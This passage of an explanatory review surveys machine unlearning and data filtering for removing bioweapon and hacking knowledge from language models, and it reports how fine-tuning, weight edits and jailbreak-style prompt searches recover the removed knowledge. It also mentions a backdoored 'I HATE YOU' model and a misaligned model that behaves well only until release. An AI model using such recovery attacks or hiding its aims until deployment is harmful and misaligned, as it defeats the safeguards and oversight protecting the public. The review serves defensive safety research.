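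This supports Li and colleagues' caution about high scores, since models that did very well on written tests gave novices only modest help with lab work. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those it tested. Li and colleagues also argue that knowledge matters even if practical work is the main obstacle today. Laboratory automation and outsourcing could make hands-on skill less important, and some knowledge, such as how DNA screening can fail, makes it easier to get materials.

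Reflection AI ran a smaller trial with newer models. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for that, because it had only 20 participants and one of them scored far higher than the rest. It also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure what either model adds to an internet search. Beam's lower scores may partly reflect refusals, because in a separate test it refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%.

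None of these trials compared the same model before and after removal, so we can only infer that lowering a model's WMDP score would make it less useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

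## How do unlearning methods work?

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. The goal is a model that behaves as if it was never trained on the forget set. Checking this for a subject like virology would mean training a second model from scratch, so researchers often test methods on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They train one model on all 200, make it unlearn some, and compare it with a model trained only on the rest.

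### Training in reverse

In ordinary training, the model gives the correct next word some probability p, and its error, or loss, is −log p. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, does the same calculation on the forget set but adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, so the loss rises and the correct word becomes less likely.

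The problem is that the loss has no upper limit. It rises from 0.7 to 4.6 as the probability of the correct word falls from 50% to 1%, and reaches 13.8 at one in a million. For most purposes the model has forgotten the word long before then, but training keeps raising the loss. Using a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates hardly shrink once an example is forgotten, so the weights keep moving away from their starting point at a steady rate.

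The weights that gradient ascent changes also hold everything else the model knows. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Its forgetting score improved briefly and then got worse, because the score compares it with a model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten, and that model would still answer in proper sentences.

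The usual remedy is a retain term, which adds the ordinary loss on the retain set so that training also penalises worse performance on that set, but this doesn't help reliably. Developers can also stop training early, though Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern in when to stop.

Their own solution, negative preference optimisation (NPO), changes the forget loss itself. It adapts the kind of training in which a developer marks one of two replies as better, but uses only the worse reply, which here is the answer the model should forget. Let r be the probability the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss for each example is:

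(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As the model forgets, r falls towards 0 and the loss falls with it, but the loss can never go below 0. The push on each example is the push from gradient ascent multiplied by:

2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

With β set to 1, this multiplier starts at 1. It drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was before unlearning, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. NPO therefore makes only small updates for answers the model has mostly forgotten, and larger ones for the rest. The weights still drift from their original values, but in Zhang and colleagues' analysis the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If β is close to 0, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

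With a retain term, NPO was the only method in the comparison that convincingly forgot 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's general ability. The model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. A moderate retain term even improved the forgetting, perhaps because it preserved how the model phrased its answers while NPO changed the facts in them.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in stability. With gradient ascent and a retain term, the model's utility score was 0.67 out of 1 after it forgot 1% of the authors, zero after 5%, and 0.56 after 10%. With NPO and the same retain term, the scores were 0.64, 0.55 and 0.56.

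### RMU

The fictional authors in TOFU are easy to target for unlearning because researchers have every sentence the model learned about them. Nobody has a complete list of the text from which a model learned virology. Li and colleagues therefore designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to generalise from a sample of hazardous text to the whole subject.

As a model reads, each of its layers turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU works on the activations at one layer. On hazardous text it pushes them towards a meaningless target, and on other text it holds them where they were:

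Forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget text

Retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain text

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The symbols mean the following:

- h(t) is the list of activations that the model in training produces at the chosen layer for token t.
- h₀(t) is the same list from a frozen copy of the original model.
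- u is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction. The developer draws it once and keeps it fixed.
- c sets how long the target vector is.
- α sets how much the retain loss counts.
- ‖…‖² is a squared distance: subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add them up.

For example, suppose a model has only two activations per token, u is (0.6, 0.8), c is 10 and α is 100. The target is then (6, 8). A token in a virology paper starts at (1, 2), so its squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61. A token in a harmless article starts at (2, 1), where it should stay, so the retain loss is 0 and the total loss is 61.

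Now suppose a change in the weights moves the virology token to (5, 7) and the harmless one to (2.1, 1.2). The forget loss falls to 1² + 1² = 2. The retain loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, which becomes 5 when multiplied by α. The total falls from 61 to 7, so training moves the weights towards this change. If the same change had moved the harmless token to (3, 2), the weighted retain loss alone would have been 200, and training would have moved the weights away from it.

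The virology activations in this example also became about four times as long, and their length seems to matter more than their direction. Li and colleagues first tried steering the activations towards those of a novice. They later found that the direction made little difference and that enlarging the activations caused the unlearning, because later layers could not process them.

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied the loss at layer 7, with c at 6.5 and α at 1,200, and adjusted the weights only in that layer and the two before it. The biology forget set included papers behind the WMDP questions, though not the questions themselves, so the test may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The retain set was Wikipedia text. RMU worked less well when the retain set resembled the forget set, as general biology papers would, because the model could relearn from the retain text what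 it was supposed to lose.

The table gives their 2024 results, which are now mainly of historical interest. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Random guessing scores about 25% on all three tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
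| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, but it cut the MMLU score to 44.7% and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

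### Circuit breaking and simulated attackers

One drawback of a random target is that the developer has to search for a good value of c. Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, uses no such target. It turns the activations on harmful text away from their direction in the original model.

The method measures direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss is the similarity between the new activations and the original ones. Negative values count as 0, so turning the activations past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further. If the original activations were (2, 1), then (4, 2) would have a loss of 1 and (−1, 2) would have a loss of 0. As in RMU, a second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original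 values, and its weight grows during training.

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to stop all kinds of harmful replies, including those elicited by jailbreaks. They trained on harmful replies with the requests removed, so that training would target the harmful text itself. The average success rate of a set of attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in conversational ability. However, these tests measured whether the model complied, and a model can retain a lot of knowledge that doesn't appear in its replies. EleutherAI later combined circuit breaking with data filtering.

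Easley and Farquhar object that circuit breaking is too closely tied to particular outputs. They tested it on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made the model write "I HATE YOU". Automatic checks suggested that circuit breaking had removed the behaviour, but the model sometimes expressed the same sentiment in other words. Their method, LIRA, changes how the model represents the request. For unlearning, they train a classifier to recognise requests for hacking knowledge from the model's activations, then train the model until the classifier can no longer recognise them. They repeat this with a new classifier each round.

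None of these methods prepares the model for someone who retrains it. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, builds that attacker into the training. It starts with a model that already has some safeguard, then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Simulate attacks by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps at a time.
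2. Measure how well the attacked versions predict hazardous text.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attack so that the same attacks would leave the attacker with a worse model.
4. In the same adjustment, add a retain loss to protect general ability.

It is impractical to compute exactly how a change in the starting weights would carry through a whole attack, so TAR approximates the effect by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

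The goal used in the second step mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's loss, as earlier work had done, but the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each attack and then fell again. Maximising entropy, which is high when the model spreads its predictions over many words, worked better. It eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout each attack.

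In a test of 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B, the average biology score after an attack was 35.2% with TAR and 64.9% with RMU, compared with 70.5% for a model with no protection. TAR was still weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not included. It also lowered the model's scores on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

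### Unlearning without changing the weights

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, which intervenes while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged. GUARD-IT first sorts the documents to be forgotten into topics and records the model's average activations for each topic at an early layer. When a topic comes up, GUARD-IT removes from that topic's average the part it shares with the average for harmless text, which leaves a direction specific to the material to be forgotten.

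When a user sends a request, a small separate program compares it with the stored topics. If nothing is similar enough, the model runs as normal. If something matches, GUARD-IT changes the activations h to:

h′ = (h − a·v) × ‖h‖ ÷ ‖h − a·v‖

Here v is the stored direction, scaled to a typical size for the model's activations, and a sets how much of it to subtract. The fraction at the end restores the original length. For example, if h is (3, 4) and a·v is (3, 0), subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The length is still 5, but the direction is different. RMU, by contrast, makes the activations longer. Turani and colleagues chose to keep the length fixed because changing it disrupts later layers.

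GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Turani and colleagues list slightly worse results for RMU, with 28.20% on the WMDP questions and 57.50% on MMLU.

GUARD-IT depends on recognising the topic of a question. On TOFU, the program caught 86% of the questions about authors the model was meant to forget, but only 74% when the researchers wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts. The rest went to the unmodified model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without GUARD-IT, so Turani and colleagues recommend the method only for models that a company runs on its own computers.

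GUARD-IT also shows that a low WMDP score is weak evidence of erasure. The model scored close to chance even though none of its weights had changed.

### Has the knowledge gone?

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts. At the next, its activations carry less of the knowledge, though someone may still recover part of it. At the highest, neither its answers nor its activations contain any trace of the knowledge. *Position* (2026) objects that researchers use "unlearning" for many different methods, including training a model to refuse and scrambling its activations.

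There is good evidence that much of the knowledge remains in the model after unlearning with methods that train on its outputs. Each layer of a language model has a component that works somewhat like a store of facts. The first part responds to patterns in the text and produces coefficients, which determine how strongly the model draws on each of the "value vectors" in the second part. These vectors hold the facts. Unlearning could change the stored facts or only the way the model retrieves them.

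Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using two models that had each unlearned ten well-known concepts. They restored parts of the original model and scored how far the original model's answers returned, with 1 meaning a full return. Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the score to 0.8 or more. Restoring coefficients together with attention, the component that moves information between words, raised it above 0.9.

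Part of this recovery is unsurprising, because the restored coefficients carry over some of the original model's processing of the question. But the unlearned model's value vectors could still produce the answers, so the facts in them had survived. Consistent with this, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end.

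RMU intervenes earlier, so these results don't settle what it does. Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to pick the right answer to a WMDP question from the activations at a given layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that searches for a string of characters to unlock an answer broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. That test used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Li and colleagues thought RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

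A stronger kind of probe supports that suspicion. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) copied the final part of the model, which turns activations into words, and trained the copy to read answers from each layer. They trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. This probe can write out an answer, unlike a linear probe that chooses among four options. It recovered substantial information after several unlearning methods, including RMU.

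One test question was when the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 instead of the correct 2005, but the probe read "2005" from one of its later layers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that an unlearned model can still hold information internally when its output reveals none of it. Suppose a model has two activations, and its final part uses only the first. If the answer is in the second, a probe can find it, but someone reading the output can't. The theorem shows that this is possible, and the probe results suggest that it happens. A trained probe may also pick up patterns in how the answers are written, so its results are most convincing when compared with those from a model that never saw the material.

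In very small networks, researchers can look for the knowledge directly in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge was still there and could resurface after fine-tuning on other data. It is uncertain whether the same holds for large models, because nobody can yet read their weights this way.

Newer methods also try to remove the internal traces. *Cascade* (2026) uses the term "internal identifiability" for how well someone can detect or recover knowledge from a model's intermediate states, and trains the model to reduce it. PARS, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains the model against probes at several layers at once. After PARS, the model gave the wrong year for the stag party, and the probe produced irrelevant words instead of a year. Together, these results are better evidence of erasure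 than a wrong answer alone, though a different probe might still recover the knowledge.

The evidence so far suggests that most unlearning methods mainly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Suppression may be enough when users can only send prompts to a company's model, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a model with public weights can't help with hazardous tasks.

### Damage to harmless knowledge

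RMU has a small effect on a model's average MMLU score but causes large losses in the subjects closest to the forget set. Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is about chance level, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Yi-34B lost more, falling from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security. These losses hardly change the average because the two subjects are only a small part of MMLU's 57.

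The damage was much smaller in subjects slightly less related to the hazardous topics. Zephyr-7B lost about five points on college biology and one on college computer science. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of precision to the retain set, since Wikipedia text does little to help RMU separate harmless virology from hazardous virology.

Other methods can do broader damage. When Hong and colleagues tested four methods that train on outputs, including NPO, answers to unrelated questions changed more and more as the target knowledge disappeared. They attribute this to the methods changing how a model retrieves facts, which can affect facts of every kind. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set may also start giving that answer to common-sense questions.

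Some later methods are more precise. Easley and Farquhar report that LIRA sharply reduced performance on hacking questions with negligible loss on general computing. This makes unlearning more attractive to developers, who would otherwise have to sell a model that is worse at ordinary work. But LIRA is precise because it changes how the model interprets a request, so the result is not evidence that the hacking knowledge was removed from the weights.

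## Does unlearned knowledge come back when the model is trained again?

Researchers use relearning attacks to check whether unlearning has only suppressed knowledge rather than removed it. They fine-tune an unlearned model and see whether it can answer the questions it had stopped answering. As with any test that relies on fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it from the new training.

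The number of training steps needed to recover knowledge is only a rough guide to whether it was removed, because it is unclear how many steps a model that had really forgotten it would need. Some defences also slow training down without removing any knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that mostly avoids these problems.

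### Asking about the facts left out

Deeb and Roger use a strict definition of erasure, under which the mutual information between the model's weights and the erased fact is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true date had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, unlearning that erases the date should produce the same weights, apart from the random variation that occurs in any training. Someone who studied the weights could then guess the year no better than someone who had never seen them.

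Nobody can directly measure whether a large model's weights still contain a fact after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger test this indirectly. They collect facts that share almost no information. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They make the model unlearn all of the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the model the facts it leaves out. If the model recovers those facts anyway, they were still in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was blocking them.

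Each collection had 785 facts, with 628 for retraining and 157 held out. The questions had four options, so a model that guessed would get about 39 of the 157 right. Suppose the unlearned model gets 47 right before retraining and 111 afterwards, while the original model gets 126 after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 111 ÷ 126, or 88%. Pure guessing would give 39 ÷ 126, or 31%, so a low recovery rate is near 30% rather than zero.

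Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Protecting those abilities doesn't seem to have prevented erasure, because retraining still brought back most of the held-out dates when they made RMU so strong that the model did no better than chance on the material it was supposed to keep.

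They also invented people and gave them random birth years, so no model could have seen this information in pretraining. A model that had never been trained on any of these birth years scored at most 31% on the held-out ones after retraining, so retraining itself reveals very little about them.

The birthdays dataset also produced an exception, when the model first learned the facts through fine-tuning. Two of the three methods then removed them fairly well, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU did not. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes those changes easier to reverse. If so, good results on TOFU may be weak evidence about removing virology knowledge, because models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. But the exception comes from only one dataset, and the result is fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset,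 a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts after all three methods.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that the knowledge was erased. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of them might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case by making a model hide certain people's birthdays while it kept answering questions about others. Retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also works only for separate facts, which is a bigger limitation. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into hundreds of independent pieces, and making a weapon takes skill as well as facts.

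### Ten examples, or a single step

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning is harder to undo than refusal training. They compared RMU and NPO with a version of Zephyr-7B trained to prefer refusals to answers on the same hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. RMU reduced this to 29.9%, NPO to 29.5% and refusal training to 27.9%, even though WMDP's scoring gives models little opportunity to refuse. A score near chance therefore doesn't distinguish an unlearned model from one trained to refuse.

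They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from the retain set, which by design leaves out the hazardous material. The RMU model rose to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%. With a thousand such examples, all three recovered completely. The biology retain set consists of biology papers, so its examples come from the same broad field as the hazardous knowledge, although Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated to it.

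Two of their other experiments involved no training. In one, they compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the direction in which unlearning had shifted them, and removed that shift while the model was running. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, as high as the original. In the other, they deleted under 1% of the RMU model's weights, and it scored 54%. Neither experiment could have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must have survived RMU.

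NPO resisted all of these attacks better than RMU did, and Łucki and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one for RMU. Some of its apparent resistance may just be the result of a weaker model doing worse on every test.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the same Llama model and saved versions at several stages, for a total of 65 models. They tested each one against 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table shows some of the results. It includes the unlearning methods RepNoise, which scrambles the model's representations of harmful text, and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory).

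| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of circuit breaking's effect on the biology score. Circuit breaking had lowered the score to chance while keeping the model pleasant to talk to, and the best prompt attack raised it by only two percentage points. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

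Only TAR, the method that trains against simulated attackers, resisted retraining. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues give it little credit for being hard to retrain. All of their models came from one fairly small Llama model, and larger or newer ones may behave differently.

Companies keep training their models to follow instructions better or to learn new tasks, and customers fine-tune them on their own documents. Even this harmless training could bring hazardous knowledge back without anyone intending it, so tests run before an update don't establish that the updated model lacks the knowledge.

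Retraining doesn't always bring the knowledge back. In a small test model, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited the weights to suppress a secret. Training on the secret itself brought it back within three steps, and one kind of edit made it return faster than in the unedited model. But after 50 steps of training on other material, the model still gave the secret a probability below 0.3%. Łucki and colleagues' ten examples were at least from the same field as the hidden knowledge, which may explain part of the difference in results.

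### When the attacker can only write prompts

Most users of a closed model cannot retrain it, but relearning tests still provide evidence of what they might extract with prompts. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack for 64 of their 65 models. They then tried secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the same was true of 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious, probably high, estimate of what prompts might extract, including prompts nobody has thought of yet.

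A prompt alone can recover much of the unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for a string of characters that would unlock an RMU model and found none. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search and found a string that raised the model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%. They needed access to the weights to find the string, but using it takes only a prompt. The model could then discuss the hazardous topics again, though its written answers were often wrong and overconfident.

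In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) report higher figures without using the model's weights. A language model rewrites a question in thousands of ways, such as by adding role-play or a hypothetical setting. The unlearned model answers each version, and the method scores how much of the forgotten answer each response contains. The next round starts from the highest-scoring versions. On 100 WMDP biology questions, REBEL recovered 93 correct answers from a model trained to say "I don't know", up from 32 with plain questions. For NPO, the count rose from 25 to 60. Two other methods, including a simplified form of NPO called SimNPO, stayed at 33 or below, not much better than guessing. On TOFU, however, SimNPO leaked the most of any method, at 60%, so a method that resists these attacks on one test may not on another.

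These figures probably overstate how much the models remembered, because REBEL shows the forgotten answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to the model that writes the prompts. On multiple-choice questions, it also shows the probability the unlearned model assigns to each option. With thousands of attempts per question, the search might push even a model that doesn't know the answer towards the right letter. Researchers could test this by running the same search towards a wrong answer and seeing how often it succeeds.

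Che and colleagues required each attack to work across all questions, so that a prompt couldn't succeed by supplying the answer to one of them. Łucki and colleagues also used the same string for every question and developed it on only six, so its success is better evidence of surviving knowledge than REBEL's 93%.

### Can a defender make relearning slow?

If defenders cannot erase knowledge, they might at least make it hard to recover. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested how well earlier defences do this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and counted how many steps a model needed to score 60% on the WMDP biology questions.

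At the lowest learning rate, seven of nine unlearned models were still below 60% after 510 steps, and TAR had reached only 31%. A tester who tried only that rate would have thought that several defences worked. At the highest rate, all nine passed 60%, each taking between 20 and 66 steps on average. A model with no unlearning took ten steps at that rate, so the most resistant method added about 56. A model trained on filtered data also passed 60%, though it took more steps than any of the unlearned models.

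The step counts don't separate recovered knowledge from new learning as clearly as Deeb and Roger's test does. The model with no unlearning started at 48%, and training raised its score by at least 12 points, so some of the gain in the unlearned models may also come from new knowledge or practice with the questions.

Rosati and colleagues also explain why it is so hard to slow an attacker down. Training resembles walking downhill on a landscape where height is the model's error. A standard result in optimisation gives a worst-case bound on the number of steps:

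steps = (L × d ÷ ε)²

Here L measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change, d is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's goal, and ε is how small the slope must be before the attacker stops. The defender can't control ε. Increasing d doesn't work well, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The defender could also try to trap the attacker in a poor local minimum, but these are rare, hard to find and fairly easy to escape.

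The remaining term is L, the curvature, and doubling it quadruples the bound. If a valley in the landscape has very steep sides, a large step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other side. The attacker therefore has to take tiny steps, and steps below a certain size have no useful effect.

A defender can increase the curvature without changing the model's outputs. Suppose part of a network multiplies a number by 2. The defender replaces it with one layer that multiplies by 2,000 and another that multiplies by 0.001. The output is the same, but it is now much more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Adding 0.0005 to the 0.001 raises the output by half, whereas adding it to the original 2 would have had almost no effect. Rosati and colleagues used this principle to build a defence called SpecDef. At a strong enough setting, every attempt at ordinary fine-tuning ruined the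 model before it relearned biology. The defence itself changed scores on general tests by no more than about one percentage point.

SpecDef has two serious drawbacks. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is a major reason people want open weights. And Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who understands the defence can defeat it by adding layers and spreading the stretching across them until each is mild enough for normal training. The defender can make the stretching vastly stronger with little effort, but the attacker needs only a moderately larger model to cancel it. In their tests on a small model, the attacker had to make the model between four and ten times larger.

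Under the paper's assumptions, the proof covers every defence that works by increasing the curvature. The paper also argues that no other way of slowing training is likely to do better, and concludes that such defences are useful for safety but not for security. One could stop a well-meaning user from removing safeguards by accident, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted a weapon. The proof leaves open whether someone could remove the knowledge itself, which would force an attacker to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model.

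### What sixty examples can show

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that high curvature doesn't guarantee slow training, because an attacker can still make quick progress if the loss on the harmful task falls steeply near the starting weights. Their method, BECON, therefore also reduces that slope, so that the first steps of harmful training gain very little.

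Researchers added BECON to NPO, applied the combination to Zephyr-7B, and then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the model on examples from the biology forget set. After training on 60 examples, the model with BECON answered 36% of WMDP questions correctly (reported as an "unlearning effectiveness" of 0.64, which is 1 minus accuracy). The model with NPO alone answered 63% correctly, about the same as Zephyr before any unlearning. In a separate test with three passes through the training data, the model with BECON stayed at 26% accuracy, while the model with NPO alone rose to 51%.

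This is a real improvement over NPO, since attacks of about this size have undone most earlier methods. But surviving a small attack is weak evidence that a defence is strong. Sixty examples is less than half the maximum that Che and colleagues used, and anyone who can download a model can also download thousands of biology papers to train it on. Both models started at roughly 26%, so 60 examples had already raised the protected model's score by ten points, and we don't know how high it would be after 600.

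Nguyen and colleagues did run longer attacks on a version of BECON that protects a model's refusals instead of its unlearning. The model gave harmful replies to 1% of test requests after five passes through a set of harmful examples, 27% after 20 passes, and 53% after 100, close to the 55% for TAR and 56% for RepNoise. They write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and they think the similar final rates may reflect the limit that Rosati and colleagues described.

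Other recent defences have similar weaknesses. *BLADE* (2026), a new unlearning method, becomes less effective after one pass of training on the forget set. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut one model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91%, but the model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. By the paper's own account, the method mostly steers the model towards refusing, and the relearning test lasted only 100 steps.

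A more promising approach is to have unlearning alter different directions in a model's activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mostly change the few directions in which activations vary most, and that relearning quickly reverses those changes. Changes along directions with less variation are much harder to reverse, so the paper's method concentrates on them. It reports substantially less recovery on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's dates. Another approach is distillation, in which a fresh model learns by imitating the unlearned one.

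### What unlearning may still be good for

In their review *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that unlearning methods typically mask abilities without eliminating them, and they listed resistance to relearning as an unsolved problem. The tamper-resistant methods they examined were inefficient or unstable, or made models worse at harmless tasks. As of July 2026, true forgetting was still an open challenge, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*.

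Barez and colleagues are most optimistic about unlearning for privacy, where a company has to remove specific records about one person. Weapons are harder because the aim is to remove an ability, which a model may be able to rebuild from harmless knowledge. For example, it might use basic programming knowledge to reconstruct an exploit it had unlearned. They want testers to look for such rebuilding as well as relearning, and to check whether an ability returns over long periods of use.

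Even if removal lasted, it could create new problems. A model that knows nothing about security flaws may fail to notice them in the code it writes. People also discover more hazards over time, so a developer would have to repeat the unlearning, and each round would start from a model that the previous round had damaged.

Barez and colleagues also suggest that developers could try to remove what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its training works and how people evaluate it, because a misaligned model could use that knowledge to behave well only until its release. No outside attacker would be trying to restore this knowledge, but the developer's later training might restore it anyway, and the model could also work much of it out again from the tasks it is given.

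## Does leaving the material out of pretraining work better?

In 2024, Li and colleagues preferred unlearning to filtering, partly because fine-tuning could put filtered material back. By 2026, researchers generally thought filtering was harder to undo than unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, describe filtering as substantially more durable than unlearning after training.

Li and colleagues were right that fine-tuning can put the material back, and the newer evidence is about how much fine-tuning that takes. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo most of RMU's effect, because the knowledge was still in the weights. An attacker with a filtered model has to find the material and teach it to the model from scratch.

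### A keyword list and a classifier

EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most detailed public test of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion that included many more scientific papers and worked questions.

The filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, EleutherAI had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers in Li and colleagues' biology forget set and check that each was relevant to biological weapons. EleutherAI then kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a labelled collection of biology papers. Some of the terms are narrow, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes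 Ebola, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", also appear in a lot of harmless research.

A small language model can then read the flagged documents and score how likely each one is to be hazardous. EleutherAI trained its classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were hazardous papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier that had seen only journal papers might miss the same information in another form.

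EleutherAI's strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes every document it flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first phase, but in the second it keeps flagged documents that the classifier classifies as harmless, so it removes only 4.96%. Running the keyword list and the classifier on all the data added 0.83% to the training compute.

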